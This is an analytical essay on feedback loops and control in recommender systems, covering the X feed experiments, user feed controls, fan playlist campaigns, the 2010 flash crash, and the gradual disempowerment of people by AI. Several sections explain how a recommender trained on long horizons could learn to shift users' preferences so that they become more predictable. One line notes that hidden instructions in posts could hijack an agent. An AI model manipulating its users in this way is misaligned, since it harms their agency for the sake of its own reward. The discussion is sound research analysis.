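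A campaign on a Chinese short-video platform is a clearer case of a feedback loop. For a week in spring 2022, the platform ran clips in which 28 celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the recommender slightly raised these clips' scores for a randomly chosen group of users, until each user had received one of the clips. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, found that the campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%, and that use stayed higher for weeks.

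Luo and colleagues conclude that many viewers already liked celebrity videos but had seldom received them, so the log contained little evidence of this taste. The reminder revealed it, and the retrained system recommended more videos of that kind. A single clip of under thirty seconds is more likely to reveal a liking than to create one that lasts for weeks, though exposure may also have created some of the taste. On this reading, the loop changed what viewers watched by changing what the company knew about them, and it need not have changed their tastes.

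### The incentive to make users predictable

A more worrying argument is that some recommenders can gain by changing their users. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) traces this argument to the computer scientist Stuart Russell. A system rewarded for predicting what users will do can improve its predictions by making them more predictable. If this increases the reward, training may select for it, even if the system has no intention to manipulate anyone.

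Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose odds depend partly on the forecast. Suppose a viewer would watch 60% of rants and 40% of cooking lessons if forecasts had no effect, and set the feedback strength at 0.2. At the stable point, the model forecasts that she will watch 62.5% of rants, and she does. If it forecasts 66.7% instead, she watches 63.3%, but the model's average error is slightly smaller. The exaggerated forecast moves her behaviour further from an even chance, which makes it easier to predict.

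Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to present conditions, from steering, which moves people towards conditions that suit the model. Ordinary retraining involves only learning. It evaluates each candidate model on data the company has already collected, so it would stop at 62.5%. Finding the better-scoring exaggeration requires either deploying several models and comparing their errors afterwards, or using a training method that accounts for later effects.

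In reinforcement learning, a program learns which actions bring the most reward over a sequence of steps. Suppose a varied feed keeps a viewer watching for ten minutes a session. A feed of nothing but rants keeps her watching for nine minutes in each of the first five sessions, until she gets used to it, and for twelve minutes in each session after that. A system that maximizes viewing time in only the next session will show her the varied feed. But total viewing time is higher with rants from the eighth session on, and after twenty sessions it is 225 minutes (45 + 180), compared with 200 for the varied feed. A system that maximizes the total over all twenty sessions therefore does better by showing her rants.

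The argument therefore depends on four assumptions:

- What people see must have lasting effects on what they do.
- Predictable viewers must be worth more to the system, which fails if they get bored and leave.
- Training must count rewards that arrive much later.
- The data must be good enough for the program to connect those rewards with the recommendations that caused them.

The third assumption does not hold for a model that only predicts the next click. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022) discusses deliberately shortening the time horizon, which in theory keeps a program from learning to exploit slow changes in people. Similarly, in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026), an adviser rewarded for approval gains by building reliance only if it values the future enough. But a company can reintroduce a long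 horizon without reinforcement learning. If managers test several short-sighted models and keep whichever retains the most users after three months, they may select one that changes its users, even though none of the models plans ahead.

Simulations support the argument when its assumptions hold. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) holds that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift users' preferences so they are easier to satisfy, and uses simulated users to study such shifts. In the simulations in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023), AI advice drastically changed simulated people's goals even when its influence was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The paper concludes that a system can serve people's intentions faithfully and still reduce their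 agency if it also reshapes those intentions. This is a modern version of Winner's reverse adaptation. In both studies, however, the researchers decided how easily their simulated people would change.

Models that make other assumptions about users reach different results. *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025) models a person who starts at one end of an opinion scale and keeps receiving recommendations from the opposite end. A passive user's opinion shifts the most. A user who steadily consumes less of the recommended content returns to their original opinion, but in the long run gets nothing from the platform.

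Evidence from deployed systems is much less direct. The sleep campaign shows that retraining can alter behaviour for weeks, but discovering an existing taste is enough to explain this, without any long-range planning by the system. The Netflix result is also inconclusive, because a viewer of moderately popular titles can be as predictable as a fan of hits. When viewing rises after an update, the system may have learned about its users, the users may have changed for other reasons, or the system may have led them to behave in ways that raise its score. To separate these explanations, researchers need records of past recommendations, which Pedreschi and colleagues say outsiders lack. Under the stated assumptions, recommenders have an incentive to make users more predictable, but these studies do not establish that a deployed recommender has done so.

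### Who steers the loop

Every viewer's behaviour affects the model, but hardly any viewer can control what it does. Suppose a million people use a feed that predicts one average figure for them all, with a feedback strength of 0.5. If one of them watches an hour less each week, the average falls by a millionth of an hour at first, and by two millionths once the loop has settled. A personalised model responds far more to a user's own viewing, but perhaps not in the way she intended. If she watches a sleep reminder to the end because she likes the actor, the model may show her more celebrities when she didn't want them. Users have a better chance of influencing a model when they act together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe research on how groups can coordinate their behaviour to get underrepresented musicians more exposure on streaming platforms.

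The designers choose the error measure, any penalty on large predictions and how prominently the feed displays what the model favours. In the one-number example, they did not choose the result of two hours, but they could have changed it. If they displayed the clips less prominently and cut the feedback strength to 0.25, her viewing would settle at 1.33 hours. They lacked a target for her viewing and a measurement of how much of it the loop had caused. Hardt's calculation gives that measurement only if her tastes and the feedback stay constant. If they drift between one retraining and the next, two steps are no longer enough to calculate it.

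Designers can also try to anticipate how a recommender would change its users' preferences. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts* proposes predicting these changes before launch and comparing them with how the same people's preferences would change without the recommender. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) considers recommendations that aim to keep preferences unchanged. In both cases, designers would have to decide which changes in users' preferences are acceptable.

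Hardt and Mendler-Dünner define a company's performative power as the largest average change in users' behaviour that any of its available actions would cause. They describe it as an ability to steer, but it measures influence rather than control. The managers of the sleep campaign chose the celebrities, the hours and the size of the bonus, but viewers' behaviour changed in the wrong direction. The recommender kept favouring celebrity videos after the bonus ended a week later, because the responses were already in the log. To get the result they wanted, the managers would have had to monitor late-night use during the campaign and keep those responses out of the next update.

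## Shares of control in a recommender system: what experiments show

The managers of the sleep campaign changed late-night viewing, but in the wrong direction. Field experiments measure the influence of other parties in a similar way, by changing one thing about the feed for some people and comparing them with people whose feed was left alone. Any difference between the groups is evidence of influence. Control is harder to demonstrate, because the party must also choose the result in advance and be able to correct the feed when it doesn't produce that result.

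### Switching the ranking off and on

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gave some users of both services a chronological feed, with the newest posts first, instead of the ranked one. Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. These users engaged less and saw a substantially different mix of political posts, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes.

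Switching off a ranked feed can leave people's political opinions unchanged even if ranking affects them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) argue that people in such a test have already been using the ranked feed, and if its effects last, switching it off will not reverse them. A full test also has to switch the ranking on for people who have not been using it.

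X made this possible in 2023 by letting users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and a ranked feed, which added posts from other accounts and left out some from followed accounts. Gauthier and colleagues recruited active American users through the polling company YouGov and did not need X's cooperation. At the start, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. At the end, 4,965 people answered a second survey. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed most or all of the time.

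The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between people who had to switch and people who stayed on the feed they already used.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on (1,206 people) | Ranking switched off (3,759 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses X no less than before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
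| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account (smaller samples) | +3.7 | +0.2 |

Chance would seldom produce differences as large as those in the middle column, but it could easily produce those in the right column. The comparison on the right included three times as many people, so a shortage of participants does not explain its weak results.

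Switching on had a modest effect, moving people 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of all the questions about policy and current news. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the shift. Neither switch had a detectable effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters).

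To find out why the two switches had unequal effects, Gauthier and colleagues asked participants to install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. News organisations supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed but only 11% in the ranked one. The ranked feed had more posts from political activists (27%, compared with 21.5%) and more conservative posts (17.1%, compared with 14.6%). Participants whom the researchers moved to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. This also changed their chronological feeds, where the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than for people who had never switched. That last figure comes from the small share of participants who ran the extension.

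On this explanation, a user who switches the ranking off still sees the accounts she discovered through it. Her veto applies only to later rankings. To undo the effects of earlier ones, she would have to go through the accounts she follows and decide which to drop.

Another possible explanation is that the two groups already differed. The people on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older and more often college-educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics, but they could not rule out differences in personality. For example, people who like to control their own feed might also react differently to a ranked one. Random assignment therefore provides stronger evidence for the effect of switching ranking on than for the explanation of why switching it off did so little.

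Users can also leave the service entirely. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated their Facebook accounts became less politically polarized. A similar test around the 2020 election reduced reported votes for Trump relative to the Democratic candidate, though the result missed the researchers' preset standard of certainty. Leaving removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking, which may be why it had political effects when switching off the ranking did not.

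The X experiment does not show that anyone at the company wanted to move opinion. Posts in the ranked feed had on average almost five times as many likes as those in the chronological one, so a formula that rewards engagement might favour activists as a by-product. An earlier study had found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content in 2016, before Elon Musk bought the company. X influenced its users' opinions whether or not anyone intended it. To control those opinions, the company would also have had to choose a target level and regularly measure how far users were from it.

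### How far a company can move its users

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, turn this kind of influence into a number that can be compared across companies. They write performative power, the largest average change that any one of a company's actions would cause in its users, as:

P = max over f of (1/n) × Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here n is the number of users, z(u) describes what user u does now, and z_f(u) describes what the same user would do if the company took action f, such as launching a new ranking model. The function dist measures how far apart these two behaviors are, E averages over chance, and Σ adds up the results for all users.

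The formula counts the size of each change and ignores its direction. Suppose a new ranking makes one viewer watch ten more minutes of political clips a day, makes a second watch ten fewer, and leaves a third unaffected. Total viewing stays the same, but the average size of the change is about 6.7 minutes. A manager who introduced the ranking to make all three watch less would have considerable power by this measure, even though only one of them watched less.

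An experiment on a single action gives a minimum for power, even though nobody can try every possible action. In the X experiment, let z be 1 for a user who follows at least one conservative account and 0 otherwise. Switching the ranking on raised the average of z by 3.7 percentage points, so X's power over this choice, among people who began on the chronological feed, was at least about 0.037. The true figure could be higher, because some users may have stopped following such accounts while others started, and a different ranking might have changed more people's choices. Because there were so few participants, the data are also compatible with any increase from 0.5 to 7 points.

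Hardt and colleagues propose another way to find a minimum that needs no experiment. A feed shows items in slots, so two videos with almost the same score can appear in different positions. If the one in the first slot gets far more viewing, the slot probably explains most of the difference. Adding up such effects over all users shows how much viewing the company could move just by reordering its list. Outsiders could do this without knowing the company's objective or deciding which market it competes in, a question that often stalls competition cases.

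The same formula applies to creators if z describes their videos instead of anyone's viewing. When a platform changes how it predicts a channel's value, creators may change the length, type or description of what they upload. In the model of Hardt and colleagues, they will bear costs up to the value they get from the platform. A creator who earns €1,000 a month there would spend up to €1,000 a month on meeting new requirements, but only up to €200 if a rival platform would pay her €800. Competition therefore reduces a company's power, while the ability to treat each person differently increases it.

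Performative power also limits what a company can gain from changing its users. Hardt and colleagues prove that if a company has little performative power, taking users' reactions into account is barely better than training on past data. A company with a lot of performative power may gain by moving people towards behaviour that is easier to predict or sell, but the proof only sets an upper limit on this gain, so the company may gain nothing.

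### Asking the feed for something else

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in a paper proposing recommenders built on large language models, use "attentional agency" to mean the ability to direct one's attention deliberately and for reasons. They argue that recommenders weaken this ability without removing it. A model that learns from pauses, clicks and likes responds to quick impulses, and a user who wants something different has to retrain the model through long use or rely on blunt tools such as muting a word. Users can still go elsewhere, but they do so less because it takes more effort.

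Lazar and colleagues object that a chronological feed leaves each user to sort through everything, which becomes unmanageable as she follows more accounts. They want people to be able to direct their feeds without doing all the sorting. Platforms have moved some way towards this by letting users say what they want to see.

In 2022 Facebook added two buttons to posts, "Show more" and "Show less", which it later renamed "Interested" and "Not interested", according to Meta's *New Ways to Customize Your Facebook Feed* (2022). Instagram later added an editable list of the topics its system predicts a user likes. The list began as a test on short videos in October 2025 and spread to the Explore page and then the main feed, according to Social Media Today's *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*.

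On 13 October 2026 Meta announced controls for Facebook that use a large language model to interpret requests in a user's own words. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports Meta's statement that recommendations can change within the same session. Meta also said that it combines these requests with the signals it already uses. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports from the company's engineering notes that a newly added interest gets extra weight for a limited period.

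These details matter when a user's requests conflict with their behavior. By 2022, engineers at Meta had noticed that some people liked a post and then asked to see fewer similar ones. A recommender can treat such a request as one more number in the score or as a rule that overrides the score.

In the example feed, the cooking lesson scored 2.36 and the political rant 2.70. Suppose a viewer asks for fewer rants and the company takes 0.5 points off every rant. The rant drops to 2.20, and the lesson goes first. Later she watches a rant for longer than usual because a friend sent it to her. The model's prediction of her viewing time for a rant rises from 30 seconds to 36, which adds 0.4 points at the formula's rate of 4 points a minute. The rant's score rises to 2.60 and it returns to the top, although her request is still in force. If the company had removed rants from the list of candidates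 instead, her longer viewing would not have brought them back.

A request's short duration can weaken it too. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can publicly post a request to the algorithm that applies for three days. PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days* reports that Meta did not explain how it weighs these requests against other signals, how it handles conflicting requests, or what happens after they expire. Instagram lets people reset their recommendations, but then personalises them again based on what they do next. TikTok says its topic controls do not remove a subject entirely.

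Trattner argues that an explicit pause or removal should last for its stated period unless the user changes it, while a request to "show less" can remain adjustable. The argument is strongest when what people pay attention to differs from what interests them. In Trattner's example, someone reads about a serious illness for two weeks while a friend waits for test results. The results are reassuring, but the feed may keep showing posts about the illness. A stricter rule also has drawbacks. Software will sometimes misjudge what belongs to a topic, and a reader who wants fewer disaster videos may still want the local newspaper's report on a flood.

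None of this shows how well the newer controls work. Trattner proposes testing them over time, by checking whether an excluded topic returns early and whether "show less" makes a topic rarer than it would otherwise have been. The second check needs a comparison group, because people may ask for fewer rants as an election ends, when rants are becoming rarer anyway. A company could apply a random half of these requests and compare how many rants the two groups of users receive.

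Even a control that works has little total effect if few people use it. Lazar and colleagues report that usually only a small minority do, but in the X experiment 24% of participants had already picked the chronological feed, perhaps because doing so took one choice and no further attention.

### Users acting together

One person's request mainly affects her own list. To change what a recommender shows to strangers, users have to change the data it learns from, which usually takes many people. In 2023, Moritz Hardt and co-authors introduced a framework for studying this under the name algorithmic collective action.

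Suppose a platform trains a model to sort videos into categories using their descriptions and the categories that uploaders choose. A group of uploaders adds an unusual phrase to its descriptions and files all of these videos under "education". The group succeeds if the trained model files other people's videos under "education" whenever they contain the phrase. For a model that gives each item the label most common for such items in its data, success has a guaranteed minimum:

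S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × Δ × ξ

α (alpha) is the group's share of the training data. S(α) is the chance that the model gives the chosen label to a randomly picked item after someone adds the phrase to it. ξ (xi) is the share of ordinary items that already contain the phrase. Δ (delta) is the largest lead, between 0 and 1, that any other label has over the chosen one among those items.

The formula comes from counting items. Ordinary items with the phrase make up (1 − α) × ξ of the data, and their lead for another label is at most Δ times that share. The group adds α in favour of its own label. The fraction subtracted from 1 compares the lead with the group's contribution, so success is almost certain when the contribution is much larger than the lead.

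A tiny group can therefore succeed if it picks a rare signal. A group that controls 0.1% of the data and picks a phrase found in one ordinary description in 100,000 succeeds at least 99% of the time, even with the worst possible Δ of 1. If the phrase occurs in one description in 1,000, the guaranteed minimum success rate falls to 0.1%. This power is narrow, because the formula covers only items with the phrase and the group has not changed how the model treats other items.

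Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, study a harder case, in which fans want a music service to recommend a new song to people whose playlists they cannot edit. In the study's data, 10% of artists received 80% of recommendations. More than 28,000 artists had signed the "Justice at Spotify" campaign for fairer payment and more openness, but a petition leaves every decision to the company. Fans have some direct influence because the model learns from their playlists.

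The model takes the songs in a playlist and recommends a fixed number that are likely to follow. A song that just misses the cut-off gets no recommendation at all, so fans gain little by spreading their effort thinly. Each fan adds the chosen song once to an existing playlist, and Baumann and Mendler-Dünner compare two ways of choosing the place:

- The fans pool their playlists, find the song that occurs most often in them and put the new song directly before it each time. They then repeat this with the playlists that are left. The model keeps finding the new song in similar company, which can lift it over the cut-off there.
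- Each fan finds the least popular song in their own playlist and puts the new one directly after it. Nearly half of the tracks in the data occurred only once, so a single placement can be the model's only evidence about what follows such a track.

The first method needs only the group's own playlists. The second needs an estimate of each song's popularity across the whole service, which fans could make from public playlists or published streaming counts.

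Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measure the return on this effort by dividing the share of other people's playlists for which the model newly recommends the song by the share of playlists that the fans changed. They call the result amplification. They trained a model released by the streaming service Deezer on a public collection of Spotify playlists and tested the methods on it. Changing as few as 60 playlists was enough for an amplification of up to 25, about 40 times the figure for an average song that occurred equally often in the training data. Putting the song at the same position in every playlist hardly worked.

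Even with these large ratios, the audiences are small. A group with 0.01% of all playlists and an amplification of 25 would get its song recommended for 0.25% of other playlists, or one in 400. That could be worth the effort for a new artist with no other exposure.

Other musicians lost little. Even when the fans held more than 3% of the playlists, recommending their song displaced another relevant song in less than 15% of cases, and no single artist bore the losses. A company might therefore see little reason to stop the fans. But this was a simulation, so no company could respond and no listener decided whether to play the song. If every artist's fans did the same, they would compete for the same limited number of recommendations, and the average gain would shrink.

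### Reordering a feed from outside

People outside a platform can also reorder its feed after it arrives. Piccardi and co-authors reported such an experiment in *Science* in 2025. According to Gauthier and colleagues, a browser extension moved posts expressing anti-democratic attitudes or hostility between parties up or down in X's ranked feed, and this influenced affective polarization.

Switching X's entire ranking on or off did not have that effect. This may be because the two feeds in the X experiment differed in many ways, while the extension targeted only the kind of post most likely to stir up hostility. The experiments involved different people at different times, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, the lack of an effect from X's ordinary ranking is weak evidence that no ranking could have one.

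The extension's designers chose a target and could move the feed towards it, but they depended on X for everything else. Their tool reordered a feed that X had already compiled and worked only for people who read X in a browser, and X could interfere with it by changing the web page. Demand for such a tool may also be low. When Gauthier and colleagues offered people extra money to run an extension that only recorded posts, 784 of 6,043 did so at the first survey.

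A more ambitious proposal, called middleware, would put recommenders from other companies between the platform and its users. Lazar and colleagues write that it has largely stalled, although the social network Bluesky offers custom feeds. Outside recommenders need records of users' behaviour to rank well, and platforms refuse to share them, citing competition and data protection law.

Lazar and colleagues hope that language models can get around this obstacle. A personal agent could read posts, compare them with a description of what its user wants and assemble a feed from several sites, without any platform's behavioural logs. The user could inspect and correct the description. They list unsolved problems, including the amount of computation required, finding candidate posts without central data, and hidden instructions in posts that might hijack the agent. Their proposal would let users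 set the ranking objective, but platforms would still hold many of the posts and could try to block such agents.

### Influence, control and veto compared

| Party and action | Influence | Control | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform, by ranking the feed | Opinions by 0.12 standard deviations and whom people follow, on X in 2023 | Of the ranking; no experiment tested it for opinions | Over any ranking, and over the service |
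| User, by choosing the chronological feed | Fewer activists and more news in her feed; no detectable change in opinions | Of whom she follows | Over later rankings, while the platform offers the choice |
| User, by stating a wish | Her own recommendations, sometimes within one session | Partial, since the platform sets the weight and the duration | Over a topic, if the platform treats her request as a rule |
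| Fans, by editing playlists | Up to 25 times their share of the data, for one song, in a simulation | Of where they place the song, but not of how the company trains its model | None, beyond withholding their own playlists |
| Outside researchers, with a browser tool | Affective polarization among people who installed it | Of the order of posts that X has already selected | None over what X sends |

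Users and outsiders can influence a feed, but the platform can cancel most of that influence. X could withdraw the chronological feed, Meta could shorten how long a request lasts, and a music service could retrain without the edited playlists. Neither fans nor researchers can change a ranking objective. Leaving is the only choice an individual can make that the platform cannot override, and the deactivation experiments suggest that leaving affects the person who does it.

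The fans had the most influence for their numbers, but the company could stop them most easily. Amplification measures influence per playlist while the model stays the same. To control how often strangers hear the song, the fans would need to see how often the service recommends it and have a way to respond if engineers changed the model.

The results do not support the idea that control is spread evenly over the network. They also do not show that the platform controls what people believe, since the average shift was only 0.12 standard deviations and Democrats moved least.

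### What a few weeks cannot show

In the X experiment, roughly 600 people moved from the chronological to the ranked feed and roughly 1,900 the other way, while the researchers left X's other users alone. The participants' clicks were far too few to change X's model noticeably, and no creator had a reason to post differently for them. If X moved all its users at once, the next model would learn from different data and creators would adapt. For example, news organisations' share of the ranked feed was less than half their share of the chronological one. If they lost that much exposure across X, some might write more like activists or leave. The effect on opinion could then be larger or smaller than the one Gauthier and colleagues measured.

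Seven weeks is also short compared with the years that people spend on a platform. The researchers surveyed people at the end of their time on the assigned feed, so the surveys cannot show whether the change in opinion would last or grow. Party loyalty changes slowly, so a longer experiment might have found an effect on it. Participants were also paid, which gave them a reason to stay on a feed they disliked, whereas ordinary users usually switch back or leave.

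The recommender may also change. Meta says in *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* that the models and signals behind Facebook's recommendations change frequently. Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can alter its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. X has since dropped its hand-written rules about relevance, so the 2023 results come from a ranking system it no longer runs in the same form.

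A test of long-run control would require a different design. Researchers could agree on a target with the platform, such as having news organisations supply a fifth of the posts people see, instead of changing a single setting. They would apply the target to a whole country, where creators and advertisers can react, and let engineers adjust the ranking for a year. If the share stayed near a fifth despite those reactions, the company would have shown that it could control the mix of posts. Testing whether it also controlled what people came to believe would require a second target and repeated surveys.

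## Networks that no one steers: self-correction and loss of influence

If a platform kept news at a fifth of its feed for a year, that would show that somebody was steering it. But a network can serve people well without a controller. Nobody steers the bread supply of a large city, yet the shops seldom run out, with farmers, millers, bakers and lorry drivers each looking after their own part of the work. Evidence that nobody controls a technical system therefore does not show that anything is wrong with it. Much depends on what corrects the network when it goes wrong, and how quickly.

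### Small steps and watchdogs

In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner sets out the political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that governments do better without a master plan. Lindblom held that people lack the information and intellect to survey every goal and policy before choosing, which is the usual ideal of planning. He thought officials should consider only policies that differ a little from the present one. Small steps also tend to keep mistakes small. For example, a council that raises bus fares by 5% and loses too many passengers can reverse the rise in its next budget.

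An official who considers so little will overlook a lot, but Lindblom expected other parties to make up for it. A roads department may ignore noise, for example, but a health agency or a residents' association will complain, and the two sides will bargain. If each neglected interest has a "watchdog" of this kind, policy can reflect more interests than any single planner could consider. Lindblom claimed only that this arrangement often does better than an attempt at a complete plan, not that every interest has a strong enough watchdog.

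Winner compares this with Adam Smith's invisible hand, the idea that a merchant who seeks only private gain often does more for society than one who tries to help it. Smith's merchants coordinate through prices and Lindblom's agencies through bargaining. In both cases the parties know their own circumstances better than a central office could, and nobody has to understand the whole system.

Winner replies that the invisible hand may stop working well when connections multiply or changes come too fast. Engineers built each technical system in a modern city to improve something, but Winner thinks the systems together cause as many troubles as benefits. Lindblom had already accepted part of this objection when he wrote that societies can absorb some kinds of change only slowly. But Winner does not say how fast is too fast, and cities also gained clean water and fire brigades by adding one thing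 at a time.

### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

The E-Mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, its price fell more than 5% in under five minutes, then recovered nearly all the loss within half an hour. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission, investigated. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates their final findings to 30 September 2010. *Flash Crash report released* (2010) quotes the official summary, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* describes the sequence of events.

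| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | A mutual fund company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion |
| 2:32 to 2:41 | High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and resell within moments, are among the buyers |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The same traders sell about 2,000 contracts to reduce their holdings, and the price falls 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | They trade more than 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls another 1.7% |
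| 2:45:28 | The exchange's software pauses E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, and the price steadies and begins to rise |
| 2:51 | The fund company's program stops selling |
| 3:08 | The price is nearly back to its level before the fall |

The fund company had set its program to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High volume usually means that there are plenty of buyers, but the high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth, which raised the volume without bringing in anyone who wanted to keep them. For example, if this trading raised the volume from 10,000 contracts a minute to 40,000, the program's sales target for the next minute would rise from 900 to 3,600.

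The Economist's *What caused the flash crash* (2010) calls this a negative feedback loop, meaning a harmful one. To engineers, however, negative feedback pushes a quantity back towards its target, as a thermostat does, and positive feedback pushes it further in the direction it is already moving. In this sense, the selling program formed a positive loop. The market usually corrects itself through a negative one, in which a lower price attracts buyers.

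That correction was working on 6 May, but too slowly. Between 2:32 and 2:45, traders who wanted to reduce their holdings for longer than a few minutes sold about 80,000 contracts net, including 35,000 from the program. Buyers of the same kind took about 50,000, roughly ten times their usual amount for that part of the day. An earlier sale by the same company suggests how much speed mattered. The company had sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, combining manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume. The sale on 6 May took about twenty minutes. Speed was not the only difference, because worries about European government debt had also unsettled the market on 6 May.

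The exchange designed the five-second pause to prevent a chain of automatic sales, in which each fall in price sets off the next (IFM, 2011). Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but could not complete a trade, which gave buyers time to respond. Buying interest then grew and the price rose, although the fund company's program went on selling for more than five minutes. The exchange could only stop trades, using a rule its staff had written into the software beforehand. The traders' own orders raised the price, and nobody at the exchange had decided what the contract should be worth or told anyone to buy.

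The pause also came at the day's lowest price, so buyers might have returned without it. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee concluded the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short after a major news event.

The shares of individual companies fared worse. Many trading firms had programmed their systems to stop when prices moved too far, and many of those systems did stop. Each firm had good reason to withdraw, but together they removed most of the buyers. Some sell orders were then matched with placeholder offers of a cent or less, which dealers had posted without expecting anyone to accept. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, made at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. The E-Mini pause had stopped buyers and sellers together, whereas the firms' separate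 stops left sellers with few buyers. In the *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*, the CFTC commissioner had already called for standard "deep breath mechanisms" across markets.

False information may have contributed too. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with placing large orders that he meant to cancel, and alleged that these orders had helped to unbalance the market. Lindblom's argument depends on the parties being informed, and such orders mislead them about how many others want to sell.

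The crash supports Winner's point about speed, because thousands of well-informed traders failed to correct a fall that lasted minutes. But the same traders then restored the price without anyone directing them, which supports Lindblom.

### Institutions that need people

A pause suits problems that are sudden, visible in a price, and possible to interrupt with little disruption. A change that takes decades may have none of these features. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them in many small steps, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys its owner.

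Kulveit and colleagues begin by arguing that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and boycotting, but more because institutions need people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for labour has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want wages, and because the buyer earns money by working. Companies that need workers and customers have to offer people something, whatever their owners care about.

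Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue, need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. In culture, a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them, which has limited the harm any belief can do.

This is plausible as a tendency, but those who depend on people's labour can still treat them terribly, as cotton planters in the American South treated the people they enslaved. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have produced atrocities. They claim only that dependence on people left those people some influence and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs. Norway presents a different difficulty, because it has earned great sums from oil and remained a democracy. It had democratic institutions before it found oil,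 and it kept taxing its citizens afterwards. Votes can apparently continue to influence a government for decades after it gains another large source of income.

The next premise is that AI can take people's place. Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved to other work. People still decide which sums a calculator does, but Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to make such decisions as well as carry them out. Companies that insist on human decisions would then lose business to faster rivals. Employers also face taxes and safety rules for human workers that do not apply to software. Once people expect machines to take over a skill, fewer will spend years learning it, which makes the replacement more likely.

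This premise is a forecast, and even at OpenAI people still set the research priorities. The forecast holds only if AI replaces people in most kinds of work, because workers whom employers cannot replace would keep their bargaining power.

People could lose influence while growing richer. Suppose households spend 70 of the 100 units spent in an economy, and a generation later they spend 140 of 1,400. They can buy twice as much, but their share of spending has fallen from 70% to 10%. A builder choosing between flats and data centres will mostly respond to the other 90% of spending. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, automated companies outbid people for land and energy until many people cannot afford necessities.

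Losing influence in one domain would weaken people's ability to correct the others, so the remaining institutions might not make up for the loss. If wages disappeared, for example, voters could tax the AI companies and share out the money, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that this moves the burden to the state. Citizens would then depend on payments from a government that no longer depended on their work. Companies could meanwhile spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades. Similarly, a government that restricted harmful AI-made culture would gain power over what its citizens read and watch.

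The tobacco case can support either side, because although the industry delayed the correction, governments did eventually restrict smoking and it declined in many countries. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that the correction came from human doctors, jurors and officials, whom institutions still needed.

### Processes that outlast the people in them

Kulveit and colleagues explain why people might lose their leverage. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) asks why stopping any one company might make little difference. He describes processes that tend to reach the same result whichever agents carry out the steps, such as a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still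 arrives. It can even be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to leave.

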